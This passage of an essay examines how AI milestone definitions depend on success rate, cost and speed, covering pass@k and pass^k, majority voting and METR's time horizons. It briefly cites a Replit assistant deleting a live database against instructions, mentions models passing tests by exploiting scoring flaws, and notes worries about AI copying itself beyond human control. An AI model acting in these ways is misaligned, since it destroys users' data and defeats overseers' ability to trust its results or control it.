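# Reliability, cost and speed conditions in definitions of AI milestones

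## What a milestone definition has to specify

An AI milestone is a stated level of AI ability whose arrival date people try to forecast. It can be as narrow as repairing faults in a company's software or as broad as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means an AI that can do more or less any mental work a person can. These forecasts help developers plan safety measures. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* that many leading AI developers have committed to choosing their safety measures according to what their models can do in tests. A developer that expects a dangerous ability next year has to prepare sooner than one that expects it in ten years.

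Forecasters define a milestone before they date it so that people can tell afterwards whether the forecast was right. AI has long had this problem. Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* describes a cycle in which someone proposes a test that only an intelligent machine could pass, a machine passes it, and people then decide that the test never required intelligence. When computers learned to play chess, for example, critics said they were merely searching through possible moves.

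The same problem affects AGI. Around the start of 2026, the writer Dean Ball argued that Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5 was basically AGI, or at least met OpenAI's definition of it. Ajeya Cotra, who edits the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, disagreed, as did many others who worry about catastrophic risks from AI. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." This definition doesn't specify a success rate, price or speed, and "outperform" could refer to any of them, so two people can agree on every fact about Claude Opus 4.5 and still disagree about whether it qualifies.

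More careful forecasts date each milestone separately. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast two. Their Superhuman AI Researcher is, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather keep it and fire all its human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. They expect it in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Their Top-Expert-Dominating AI is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and they put the chance that it arrives before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

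### What "can do" leaves open

Even a modest milestone such as "AI can do a programmer's repairs" leaves open how often the AI succeeds, what it costs and how long it takes. A hypothetical AI that repairs software faults might succeed in 50% of its attempts, with each attempt costing $40 and taking 20 minutes. A human programmer working on the same faults might succeed 90% of the time, cost $400 a fault and take a working day.

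An attempt is one run at a task, from reading the instructions to handing in a result or giving up. The success rate is the share of attempts that succeed, either at one task or across a set of tasks. The programmer's figures are a human baseline, meaning the measured results of people who attempted the same tasks under stated conditions. The AI meets some definitions of the milestone but not others.

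| The AI "can do a programmer's repairs" if it... | AI | Programmer | Does the AI qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| has ever repaired such a fault | yes | yes | Yes |
| succeeds in at least half its attempts | 50% | 90% | Yes, just |
| succeeds at least as often as a programmer | 50% | 90% | No |
| succeeds 99.9% of the time | 50% | 90% | No, and neither does the programmer |
| costs no more per successful repair | $80 | $444 | Yes |
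| finishes an attempt at least as fast | 20 minutes | one day | Yes |
| is as reliable, as cheap and as fast, all at once | | | No |

The cost figures are the price of an attempt divided by its chance of success: $40 / 0.5 for the AI and $400 / 0.9 for the programmer. They include no cost for checking repairs or for the harm from bad repairs that nobody notices. Suppose the company checks nothing and each bad repair costs it *D* dollars in lost business. Handing a fault to the AI then costs 40 + 0.5*D* dollars on average, and handing it to the programmer costs 400 + 0.1*D*. With the same prices and success rates, the AI is cheaper when *D* is below $900, as for a hobby website, and the programmer is cheaper when *D* is above $900, as for a bank's payment system.

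An AI may also meet the conditions at different times. Suppose the next version succeeds 92% of the time but costs $600 an attempt, because it tries dozens of approaches before settling on one. It is now more reliable than the programmer but more expensive, at about $652 per successful repair. A forecaster whose definition has only a reliability condition would say the milestone had been reached, while one who also requires the AI to be as cheap as a person would say it had not.

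### What a 50% success rate can mean

"Succeeds 50% of the time" can mean that the AI has an even chance of repairing each fault, or that it always repairs half the faults and never repairs the other half. Real systems fall in between. METR, a research organization that tests AI models, summarizes a model's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that the model completes at a stated success rate. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

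A milestone definition has to specify how reliably a system must succeed, because the gap between "sometimes" and "reliably" can be large. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports results for Claude Opus 4.6 on 19 software tasks that would take people an estimated eight hours or more. The model solved 14 of them at least some of the time, and four reliably. It could therefore do 74% or 21% of these tasks, depending on which standard the definition uses.

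The AI Futures Project, which forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher, also defines a programming milestone called the Automated Coder. AI reaches it when an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This definition seems to avoid the need to set thresholds for reliability, price and speed, because the company would weigh all three in making its choice. One reader objected that the wording was still ambiguous.

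Suppose an AI succeeds in 50% of its attempts to repair a company's software faults, and each attempt costs $40 and takes 20 minutes. If its failures are random and the company's tests catch every bad repair, the company can rerun the AI until a repair works. This takes two attempts on average, or $80 and 40 minutes, and leaves the company little reason to keep its programmers. If the AI fails on the same half of the faults every time, rerunning it doesn't help, and a company without programmers would leave half its faults unrepaired. The company's choice therefore depends on whether the failures are random, which the 50% figure doesn't show.

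### How much reliability is enough

People who assess dangerous abilities tend to treat occasional success as enough. Kwa and colleagues write that they cannot rule out catastrophic harm from a system that does month-long tasks at only 50% reliability. The dangers they consider include an AI that develops biological or nuclear weapons on its own, or one that copies itself and adapts outside human control. Presumably the reason is that someone who wants to do harm can discard the failures and needs only one working weapon. If the invented AI broke into computer systems at the same success rate at which it repairs them, its failures would not reassure anyone in charge of security. The argument is weaker where a failed attempt alerts the defenders or uses up scarce materials, so even for dangerous abilities the right threshold depends on how much a failure hinders the attacker.

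A low reliability threshold also suits some benign goals. Lewis (2026) suggests in *General capability* that for scientific breakthroughs, any success rate at all may be transformative, and a higher rate would only be a bonus.

Those who forecast job replacement are more likely to compare the AI with people. Employers already use reviews, tests and second opinions to handle human mistakes, so an AI that errs no more often than the staff could in principle take over within the same arrangements. To judge when AI reaches human level, *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* proposes using the longest task length at which a model still succeeds more often than the human baseline, instead of a fixed 50% success rate. As a stand-in for human ability, the fixed rate is too lenient where people succeed 90% of the time and too strict where they succeed 30% of the time.

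Matching people on a test has not so far meant replacing them. GDPval is an OpenAI benchmark, a standard set of test tasks that hundreds of experts helped build from real work in the US economy. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* notes that GPT-5.2 matched industry experts on it, but AI's effects on the economy remained muted. METR's explanation for the limits of its own tests probably applies here too. Test tasks are self-contained, and a newcomer can do them without knowing the organization, while most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and results that no program can score. A definition aimed at jobs therefore has to state which work the AI must do as reliably as a person, and in what setting.

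Builders of safety-critical products want near-perfect reliability. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes aviation as a model, where the US regulator's target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Lewis describes an autopilot's progress as a "long march through the nines", from 99% to 99.9% and onward, in which anything short of the last step is equally useless. METR (2026), in a note on the limits of its time horizons, says that some less dramatic tasks also need a success rate of 98% or more, because errors are serious and checking is hard. The invented programmer, at 90%, would not qualify for those tasks either.

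Rabanser and colleagues separate consistency from success. They run a task several times, find the share *p* of runs that succeed, and score consistency as (2*p* − 1)². An AI that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. If the repair AI fails on the same faults every time, the company can learn which ones they are and send them to a person. If it fails at random, every repair is suspect. A company that cannot check repairs would therefore rather have predictable failures, but one that can check them easily would rather have random failures, because it can try again.

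A success rate also doesn't measure how bad each failure is. Rabanser and colleagues cite an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it. A success rate counts this the same as a failed repair that changes nothing. They keep their safety score out of the overall average because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and does catastrophic damage the other 1% would still score well.

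### Conditions and facts about current models

A definition may need a speed condition even if today's models usually meet it. Requiring the AI to work at least as fast as a person excludes very little at present, because METR has observed that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete successfully. But developers can often raise the success rate by using more computing per task, and Kwa and colleagues judged in 2025 that developers could spend far more this way before AI cost as much as an expert. The speed condition would matter again if a system reached human-level reliability by working for a week on each fault.

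A time horizon describes how long tasks take skilled people, not a model's speed or stamina. Cotra reports that METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours in early 2026, but the model may finish 12-hour tasks in a fraction of that time. METR chose the 50% success rate behind most published horizons for measurement, not because it judged 50% to be good enough. In its note on limits, METR warns that a 50% horizon of some number of hours does not mean people can hand over every task shorter than that.

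Findings about reliability go out of date in the same way. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. If reliability caught up with capability in the next generation of models, that finding would no longer describe current models, but a definition that requires consistent performance would not need to change, and the new models would meet it.

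A milestone may also require a success rate that current evidence can't measure. METR says that it cannot estimate time horizons at a 99% success rate without much larger and cleaner sets of tasks. A forecaster who believes that a job needs 99% should still write 99% into the milestone. The forecast date then depends on extrapolating from lower success rates, and the forecast should explain the reasoning for that extrapolation.

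## One success, most successes or every success

Suppose an AI that succeeds in half its attempts tries eight times to repair the same software fault. Whether it "can" repair the fault depends on the test. The most lenient test requires at least one attempt to work, and researchers call the chance of this pass@k, where *k* is the number of attempts. The strictest test requires all eight to work, and the chance of that is pass^k. A majority vote, which judges only the most common answer from several attempts, falls between the two.

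Pass@k and pass^k come from different kinds of work. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Mark Chen and colleagues at OpenAI, 2021) used pass@k to test models that write short programs. A programmer can generate ten drafts of a program, run tests on each and keep one that passes, so one good draft is enough. Shunyu Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k in 2024 with τ-bench. In this benchmark, an AI agent handles customer-service requests such as refunds and changed bookings. An airline receives the same request from thousands of customers, and each deals with the agent once, so an agent that gets the refund right only on its third try has already failed two of them.

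### The arithmetic for a single task

Let *p* be the AI's success rate on one task, and suppose that its attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one attempt doesn't change the odds of the next. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − *p*, so all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ᵏ. In every other case at least one attempt succeeds:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

All *k* attempts succeed with probability *p* multiplied by itself *k* times:

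pass^k = *p*ᵏ

An AI with *p* = 0.5 has a 99.6% chance of passing under pass@8 and a 0.4% chance under pass^8. For an even chance of passing, it would need a success rate of 8.3% under pass@8 and 91.7% under pass^8.

The number of attempts matters as much as the choice of test. As *k* grows, pass@k climbs towards 100% for any system that ever succeeds, and pass^k falls towards zero for any system that ever fails. Someone guessing at random on a four-option question has a 90% chance of being right at least once in eight tries. A milestone that requires an AI to do something "at least once" therefore sets no real threshold unless it states the number of tries and rules out success by guessing.

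Researchers don't know *p*, so they run each task *N* times and count the successes, *C*. Putting *C*/*N* into the formulas gives estimates that are, on average, slightly too low for pass@k and slightly too high for pass^k. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives an unbiased estimate of pass@k, which is the share of all possible groups of *k* runs out of the *N* that contain at least one success. If an AI succeeds in four of eight runs and *k* is 2, there are 28 possible pairs of runs. Six of these pairs contain two failures, so the estimate of pass@2 is 22/28, or 79%, compared with 75% from the formula. The same method gives 21% for pass^2, because six of the 28 pairs contain two successes.

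### Why the formulas fail for a whole set of tasks

These formulas describe a single task, but a published success rate is usually an average over many tasks. Using that average in the formulas gives badly wrong answers, because a task the AI has just failed is probably one that is hard for it, so it is likely to fail that task again.

METR's results for GPT-5 show how large the error can be. The model always solved a third of the tasks, never solved another third and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose it succeeds half the time on the mixed third. Its average success rate is then 50%, as in the example above, but pass@8 is (1 + 0 + 0.996)/3, or 66.5%, and pass^8 is (1 + 0 + 0.004)/3, or 33.5%. Seven extra attempts raise the share of tasks solved by only 16.5 percentage points, because retries don't help with the third that the model never solves.

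METR runs each task six times, so with more runs an AI would probably fail at least once on some of the tasks in the "always" group. An AI with a true success rate of 90% on a task would still succeed in all six runs 53% of the time.

Several 2026 benchmarks repeat each task often enough to show the same pattern in newer models. *FinancialAuditBench* (Huang, Babu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 45 tasks from the audits of invented companies. In each task, the model received a folder of company records and had to complete a workpaper, a spreadsheet in which auditors record the evidence they examined and their conclusions. A workpaper passed only if it met every item on a checklist, about ten on average. Each model attempted each task eight times. The table compares the results of four of the models with what the formulas would predict from their single-attempt success rates.

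| Model | One attempt | At least one of 8 | Formula predicts | All 8 | Formula predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 87% | over 99.9% | 44% | 5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 76% | 99% | 13% | 0.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 29% | 58% | 93% | 0% | under 0.01% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 28% | 44% | 92% | 18% | under 0.01% |

Claude Opus 5.5 solved 20 of the 45 tasks on every attempt, 19 on some attempts and six on none. Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash have almost the same success rate on a single attempt, but Kimi solved 26 tasks at least once and none every time, while Gemini solved 20 at least once and eight of those every time. Kimi therefore suits someone who can pick out a correct workpaper from several attempts. Someone who can't would do better with Gemini, provided they know which eight tasks it solves every time.

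The gap remains when researchers use many more tasks and attempts. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, ran models 20 times on each of 507 business tasks, such as refunding part of an order or updating an insurance claim. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of attempts and solved 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times. If every task had been equally hard for it, it would have solved only about 0.03% of them all 20 times. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, succeeded in 51.7% of attempts. It solved 89.4% of the tasks at least once and 10.9% every time, so it "can do" about nine in ten of the tasks if one success is enough, but only about one in ten if every attempt must succeed.

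Failures tend to recur because a new attempt doesn't remove their causes. In the audit benchmark, the average pass rate across all models was 95% for checking that a company's list of journal entries was complete and 4% for checking the money its customers owed. Auditors who reviewed the failed workpapers kept finding the same mistakes. For example, a model would open the most obvious document, fail to find a detail there and conclude that nobody had supplied it, although a fuller log in the same folder contained it.

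In *DMAIC-Bench*, Peng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 97 tasks that imitate projects to improve quality in factories. The agent has to run statistical checks, and if a check fails it must stop or change course, because any later analysis would be invalid. An attempt succeeded only if the agent made every such decision correctly. Thirteen agents each tried every task three times. Individual agents solved 23% to 37% of the tasks at least once and 10% to 29% all three times.

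The ranking of those agents depends on whether they must solve a task once or every time. GLM-5.3-Flash solved more tasks at least once in three attempts (36, against 32 for GPT-6 Astra), but GPT-6 Astra solved more tasks all three times (28, against 19). A forecaster would learn almost the same thing about GPT-6 Astra from one attempt as from three. On the 18 tasks that required a change of course, 11 of the 13 agents solved none all three times, and the best agent solved two.

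### When a majority vote helps

A vote is attractive because it needs no answer key. If a question has two possible answers and an AI gives the right one 60% of the time, the majority of five independent votes is right whenever at least three of them are:

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ = 68%

With 101 votes the chance rises to about 98%.

Counting votes only makes sense if people can tell when two answers are the same. That is easy for a number or a yes-or-no answer, but two correct repairs of the same software fault may have no line in common, and two correct audit workpapers will usually differ in wording. Voting on each small step of a long task is sometimes easier than voting on the finished work.

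The right answer also has to be the AI's most common one, though it doesn't need an outright majority. If an AI is right 40% of the time and its mistakes are scattered over dozens of different answers, enough votes will still pick out the right one. But if it is right 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer 50% of the time, adding votes makes that wrong answer more likely to win.

Voting can therefore lower the average success rate even of an AI that is right more often than not. Suppose an AI has a 90% chance of correctly answering each question in one half of a set of yes-or-no questions and a 30% chance for each question in the other half, so its average is 60%. Taking the majority of five votes raises the 90% to 99% but lowers the 30% to 16%, so the average falls to 58%. Voting would not change the average of an AI that resembles GPT-5 near its time horizon, which always succeeds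 on a third of tasks, always fails on a third and has a 50% chance on the rest.

Using several different models doesn't always make their errors less alike. In one of the factory tasks, inspectors judge circuit boards by eye, and two studies in a row show that their judgments are too inconsistent to trust, so the correct response is to stop. Peng and colleagues found that all 13 agents calculated the failing result correctly and then analysed the production data anyway, so a vote among them would also have been wrong.

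### What the 2026 studies found about consistency

Forecasts of milestones with strict tests depend partly on whether AI is becoming more consistent. Rabanser and colleagues found small gains in reliability when they compared models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted each task five times. The tasks included 165 from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that requires web browsing and work with files, and 26 from τ-bench. The researchers limited the τ-bench set to 26 tasks after other researchers had found errors in many of the original ones.

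They divide reliability into four dimensions:

- Consistency is whether repeated runs end the same way, follow similar steps and use similar amounts of money and time.
- Robustness is whether the agent still succeeds when a tool fails, a data format changes or someone rewords the request.
- Predictability is whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results.
- Safety is how often the agent breaks rules and how much harm this does.

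Rabanser and colleagues average consistency, robustness and predictability into an overall score. It improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, much less than accuracy did. Newer models were better at estimating their chances of success, and most models coped well with failing tools. Many were still sensitive to a rewording of the same request, and whether they succeeded still varied from run to run. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more because they know more ways to approach a task.

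Their consistency score may also explain some of this. A model that never solves a task gets a perfect score, and if it improves to solving the task half the time, its score drops to zero. Progress on hard tasks can therefore look like a loss of consistency. Pass^k counts only successes, so it can't fall in this way and is the better guide to when an AI will do a job dependably. In the audit benchmark, the two models with the highest success rates on one attempt, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1, also had the highest pass^8, at 44% and 31%. No other model exceeded 18%.

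In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) studied why agents perform inconsistently on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks done through the screen, mouse and keyboard. An agent running on GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten attempts and about 36% in all ten.

Randomness in how models choose their words may make their results inconsistent. The researchers removed it from three open models and measured how many tasks each solved three times out of three. Two models improved, from 12.5% to 18% and from 15.2% to 20.5%, but the third fell from 22.2% to 16.6%. When the researchers made cosmetic changes to the screen between runs, the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved three times out of three fell from 61% to 56%.

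Clearer instructions helped more. When the researchers rewrote each task to state what the grading program would look for, GPT-5's pass^3 rose from 45% to 58%. GPT-5 succeeded on 68% of single attempts with the new instructions, compared with 65% with the old ones even when it could retry up to five times after learning that it had failed. So some of the agent's apparent unreliability comes from guessing differently each time about what an ambiguous request means. These results somewhat overstate the agent's reliability, because the researchers took the clarifications from the grading program, which real users don't have.

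After two rounds of giving agents a plan drawn from their earlier attempts, GPT-5's pass^3 rose from 58% to 65%, while Claude's fell from 67% to 66%. The method relied on knowing which earlier attempts had succeeded.

### Does one success prove an ability?

One argument for accepting a single success is that some tasks are very unlikely to be completed by luck. A person may guess the answer to a multiple-choice question, but nobody repairs a complicated piece of software by luck, because almost all possible changes to it would fail. If a model produces a working repair once in 20 attempts, it must have most of the knowledge the repair requires. Another argument is that for some goals, such as a scientific breakthrough, one success is enough.

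Occasional success can also be a sign that dependable success is within reach. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* describes the gap between pass@1 and pass@k as a pool of solutions that a model can already produce, but not consistently, and notes that developers can train the model to make them more likely. Li and colleagues took a similar approach, training Qwen3.8-27B on 187 separate tasks chosen because the model sometimes solved them. Its success rate on the 507 test tasks rose from 52% to 61%, still far below the 89% of tasks that the untrained model could solve at least once in 20 attempts. Pass@k describes repeated attempts by the current model, and it neither predicts nor limits how well the model will do after training.

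Failing every time doesn't prove that an ability is missing, either. In the factory tasks, GPT-6 Astra made the right decision at only 23% of the points where it should have stopped or changed course. Peng and colleagues then added a paragraph to the instructions saying that a justified early stop counted as finished work. The figure rose to 79%, but at points where the model should have carried on, its correct decisions fell from 82% to 67%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro stayed at 23% with or without the new paragraph. GPT-6 Astra evidently had much of the ability already, but three attempts with the original instructions would not have shown it. Measured pass@k therefore depends on how well the testers write the instructions.

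The main objection to counting one success is that choosing the good attempt is part of the ability. A student who hands in 20 different answers to an exam question, one of them correct, hasn't solved it. Pass@k is calculated as if a judge who can recognize a correct answer picked it out and discarded the rest. If the AI could judge its own attempts this well, it would hand in only its best one, and its success rate on one submission would rise to its pass@k. For GPT-6 Astra on the audit tasks, a perfect judge would raise the success rate from 44% to 76%.

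Some evidence suggests that models are poor judges of their own work. Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence after each task, and checked whether successful attempts got higher ratings than failed ones. Recent models are generally better at this on τ-bench but not noticeably better on GAIA, where some of the newest did worse than earlier ones. Whether pass@k is useful to a user therefore depends on who or what picks out the successful attempt, which may be a person or a program instead of the AI.

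Even a perfect judge doesn't help if failed attempts do damage. Li and colleagues restored every database to its starting state before each of the 20 attempts, as any fair test must. Without such resets, a shop that lets an agent try 20 times to refund part of an order may send several refunds to the wrong customers before it gets one right. Pass@k describes something a user could really do when retries are harmless, as with software repairs on a private copy of the code, but not when each attempt has real effects.

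### Consistency as part of general intelligence

Some people think consistency belongs in the definition of AGI. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, argued in interviews during 2025 that models that could win medals in mathematics competitions but still made mistakes on much easier problems were too inconsistent to count. On this view, general intelligence should carry over from one problem to a similar one. A person who understands long division can still do it when someone rewords the question, so a model that can't may be relying on something narrower than understanding. Rabanser and colleagues found that models were sensitive to rewording, which is evidence for this view, though they also found that the newest models were modestly better.

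In chess, avoiding mistakes seems to be a large part of the skill. Lewis points out that the best chess programs never lose to people, less because they play brilliant moves than because losing at a high level takes a clear mistake, which the programs don't make. But he doubts that avoiding errors should count for essentially everything. It would be odd to call a mathematician unintelligent because nine of her ten ideas fail, if the tenth solves a famous problem. People are also inconsistent, so a definition of AGI that required perfect pass^k for a large *k* would exclude every human.

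Hassabis's complaint is also about consistency across tasks, which pass^k doesn't measure. An AI can get consistent results on repeated attempts at each task and still be uneven in its ability across tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash was fairly consistent from attempt to attempt on the audit tasks, in part because it failed 25 of the 45 every time, but that kind of consistency doesn't make an AI general. A definition of AGI that requires consistency in Hassabis's sense needs a wide range of tasks, including easy ones, as well as a strict rule about repeated attempts.

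For a narrower milestone, the choice of rule can decide whether it has already been reached. Suppose a forecaster had defined the milestone as an AI that can do 80% of the audit tasks, or 36 of the 45. Claude Opus 5.5 has reached it if one success in eight attempts is enough, since it solved 39 tasks at least once. If all eight attempts must succeed, it falls short, with only 20 tasks. It could get to 36 without learning any new tasks, by succeeding every time on 16 of the 19 that it now solves only some of the time.

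## Task length at a chosen success rate

Success rates on the audit benchmark depend on which 45 tasks the researchers included. If they added ten easy workpapers, every model's score would rise without any model improving. METR's time horizons avoid this problem by fixing the success rate and letting the task length vary. A forecaster can define a milestone as, for example, a time horizon of one working month at 80% success. The definition has to state both numbers, because the same model may have a horizon of 12 hours at one success rate and little more than an hour at another.

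### From tasks to a curve

METR starts with a suite of tasks. Kwa and colleagues used 170 in their 2025 paper, mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take people a few seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a particular kind of program. One nine-minute task is to find and fix a mistake in the input files of a molecular simulation, and one eight-hour task is to speed up a program for testing trading strategies 30-fold. Each task comes with instructions, any files it needs and a program that scores the result. METR counts something as a single task only if people couldn't easily split it into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as a thousand separate one-hour tasks.

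Researchers then time skilled people doing the tasks with the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR hires professionals with about five years' experience on average and pays bonuses for success and for speed. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts only. If one person takes 30 minutes and another takes two hours, the length is √(30 × 120) = 60 minutes, compared with an ordinary average of 75. If nobody has completed a task while being timed, researchers estimate its length.

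Each model attempts every task several times (eight in the 2025 paper), and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. Where a task has a sliding score, METR sets the pass mark at roughly human performance, so a model that comes close to that mark still fails. Reviewers also look for passes earned by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and correct those results.

METR then fits a curve to each model's results:

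success rate = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵇ)

Here *t* is the task's length in human time, and the fitting procedure picks the values of *h* and *b* that best match the model's passes and fails. When *t* equals *h*, the fraction (*t*/*h*)ᵇ is 1 and the success rate is 50%, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The slope, *b*, determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Only ratios of lengths matter, so going from one hour to two multiplies the odds of failure by the same factor as going from ten hours to 20. Some tasks are very similar, such as crosswords of different sizes, and a model that can do one can often do the rest. METR therefore gives a family of 16 similar tasks the weight of four separate ones.

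Rearranging the curve gives the time horizon at any success rate *p*:

*p*-horizon = *h*(1/*p* − 1)^(1/*b*)

METR finds a doubling time by plotting the leading models' horizons on a logarithmic scale against their release dates and fitting a straight line.

### Reading the curve at 50% and 80%

GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes but an 80% horizon of only 25 minutes, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. At *p* = 0.8, 1/*p* − 1 is 1/4, so the formula becomes 25 = 137 × (1/4)^(1/*b*), which gives *b* = ln 4 / ln(137/25), or about 0.81. The two horizons determine the rest of the curve, which predicts that GPT-5 succeeds on 66% of one-hour tasks and 26% of eight-hour tasks, and that its 90% horizon is about nine minutes.

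Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026. METR first put its 50% and 80% horizons at 14 hours 30 minutes and 1 hour 3 minutes, so *b* = ln 4 / ln(870/63), or about 0.53. The table shows how the gap between the two horizons had grown over the previous year.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio | Slope *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 59 min | 15 min | 3.9 | 1.01 |
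| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 137 min | 25 min | 5.5 | 0.81 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 min | 27 min | 10.7 | 0.58 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 870 min | 63 min | 13.8 | 0.53 |

In late 2025, the 50% horizon doubled from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5, while the 80% horizon barely changed. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* concluded that the model excelled mainly on longer tasks.

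Confusing the 50% and 80% horizons can make a wrong forecast look right. According to a reader who replied to tdo, one forecast in AI 2027, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, was that the 80% horizon would reach about four hours by the end of that year. The best published 80% horizon at that point was about half an hour, but Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes would have seemed to confirm the forecast.

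### From 59 minutes to 27 hours

Kwa and colleagues reported in March 2025 that the 50% horizon had doubled every 212 days since 2019, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. The 80% horizon had doubled every 213 days. If the trend continued, the 50% horizon would reach 167 hours, one working month, between late 2028 and early 2031.

In January 2026, METR released a larger suite of 228 tasks, which more than doubled the number that take people eight hours or longer, from 14 to 31. Estimates for existing models changed as a result. GPT-5's 50% horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5's from 289 to 320, while those of two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Because estimates rose for newer models and fell for older ones, the trend line since 2023 became steeper.

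| Published | Models included | 50% horizon doubles every |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | 212 days |
| January 2026 | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days |
| January 2026 | since 2023 | 131 days |
| January 2026 | since 2024 | 89 days |
| November 2026 | update with harder tasks | about 110 days (3.6 months) |

In the January figures, growth is faster when measured from a later starting point, which suggests that progress sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* tested this by fitting different curves to four measures of AI ability and checking how well each curve predicted data it hadn't been fitted to. Three of the four measures, including METR's 50% horizon, showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

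By spring 2026, the best models could do so many of the tasks that the suite no longer measured them well. Estimating the task length at which a model's success rate drops to 50% requires many tasks that it fails as well as many that it passes. METR's corrected 50% horizon for Claude Opus 4.6 was 11 hours 59 minutes, but Cotra, who works at METR, gave a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, it put a notice on its results page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

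On 20 November 2026, METR published an update with longer and harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that public models have 50% horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that these horizons double about every 3.6 months. At that pace, the 50% horizon would reach one working month in the second half of 2027.

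Cotra's forecasts show how hard it is to compare horizons measured on different task suites. In January 2026, her median forecast for the best 50% horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. In March, after the result for Claude Opus 4.6, she thought this was much too low. The November figure is only slightly above 24 hours, but METR measured it on harder tasks, so it doesn't show whether the January forecast was too low.

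The 27-hour figure is also a 50% horizon. Applying it to a milestone that requires 80% success also requires the slope of the model's success rate against task length. A model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours would have an 80% horizon of about seven hours with Claude 3.7 Sonnet's slope, about five with GPT-5's, and about two with Claude Opus 4.6's.

### Why the headline figure uses 50%

Kwa and colleagues at METR adapted their method from item response theory, a statistical framework that exam designers use to rate both questions and students. The theory commonly defines a question's difficulty as the level of ability at which a student has an even chance of answering it correctly. METR instead estimates the task difficulty at which a given model has an even chance of success, measuring difficulty by how long the task takes humans.

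Measurement errors also distort the horizon least at a 50% success rate. If a few faulty tasks made success rates on the GPT-5 curve look one percentage point lower than they are, the measured 50% horizon would be the task length at which true success is 51%, which is about 5% too short. The 80% horizon would be about 8% too short. The 99% horizon would be impossible to read, because the model would have to succeed every time to appear to succeed 99% of the time.

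METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task lengths. This is probably because a model that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 300 tasks without a failure, so a clean run of that length is fairly good evidence that a model's failure rate is below 1%. With 50 tasks, the same model would have a 61% chance of a clean run. METR's January suite had 228 tasks in total, with lengths from seconds to more than 20 hours.

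Measuring a 99% horizon would require a suite in which far fewer than 1% of tasks were broken or unfair. If 2% were impossible, no model could score above 98%, and METR would estimate every model's 99% horizon as zero. The tasks would also have to be varied, because a suite that left out the kinds of task an AI fails in real use would overstate the AI's reliability. Most would have to be very short. The formula puts GPT-5's 99% horizon at about 29 seconds, although the curve is unreliable that far from the data.

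METR expects the true horizon at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons it publishes have followed similar trends. But METR derives both from the same fitted curve, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

### What the 80% reading adds

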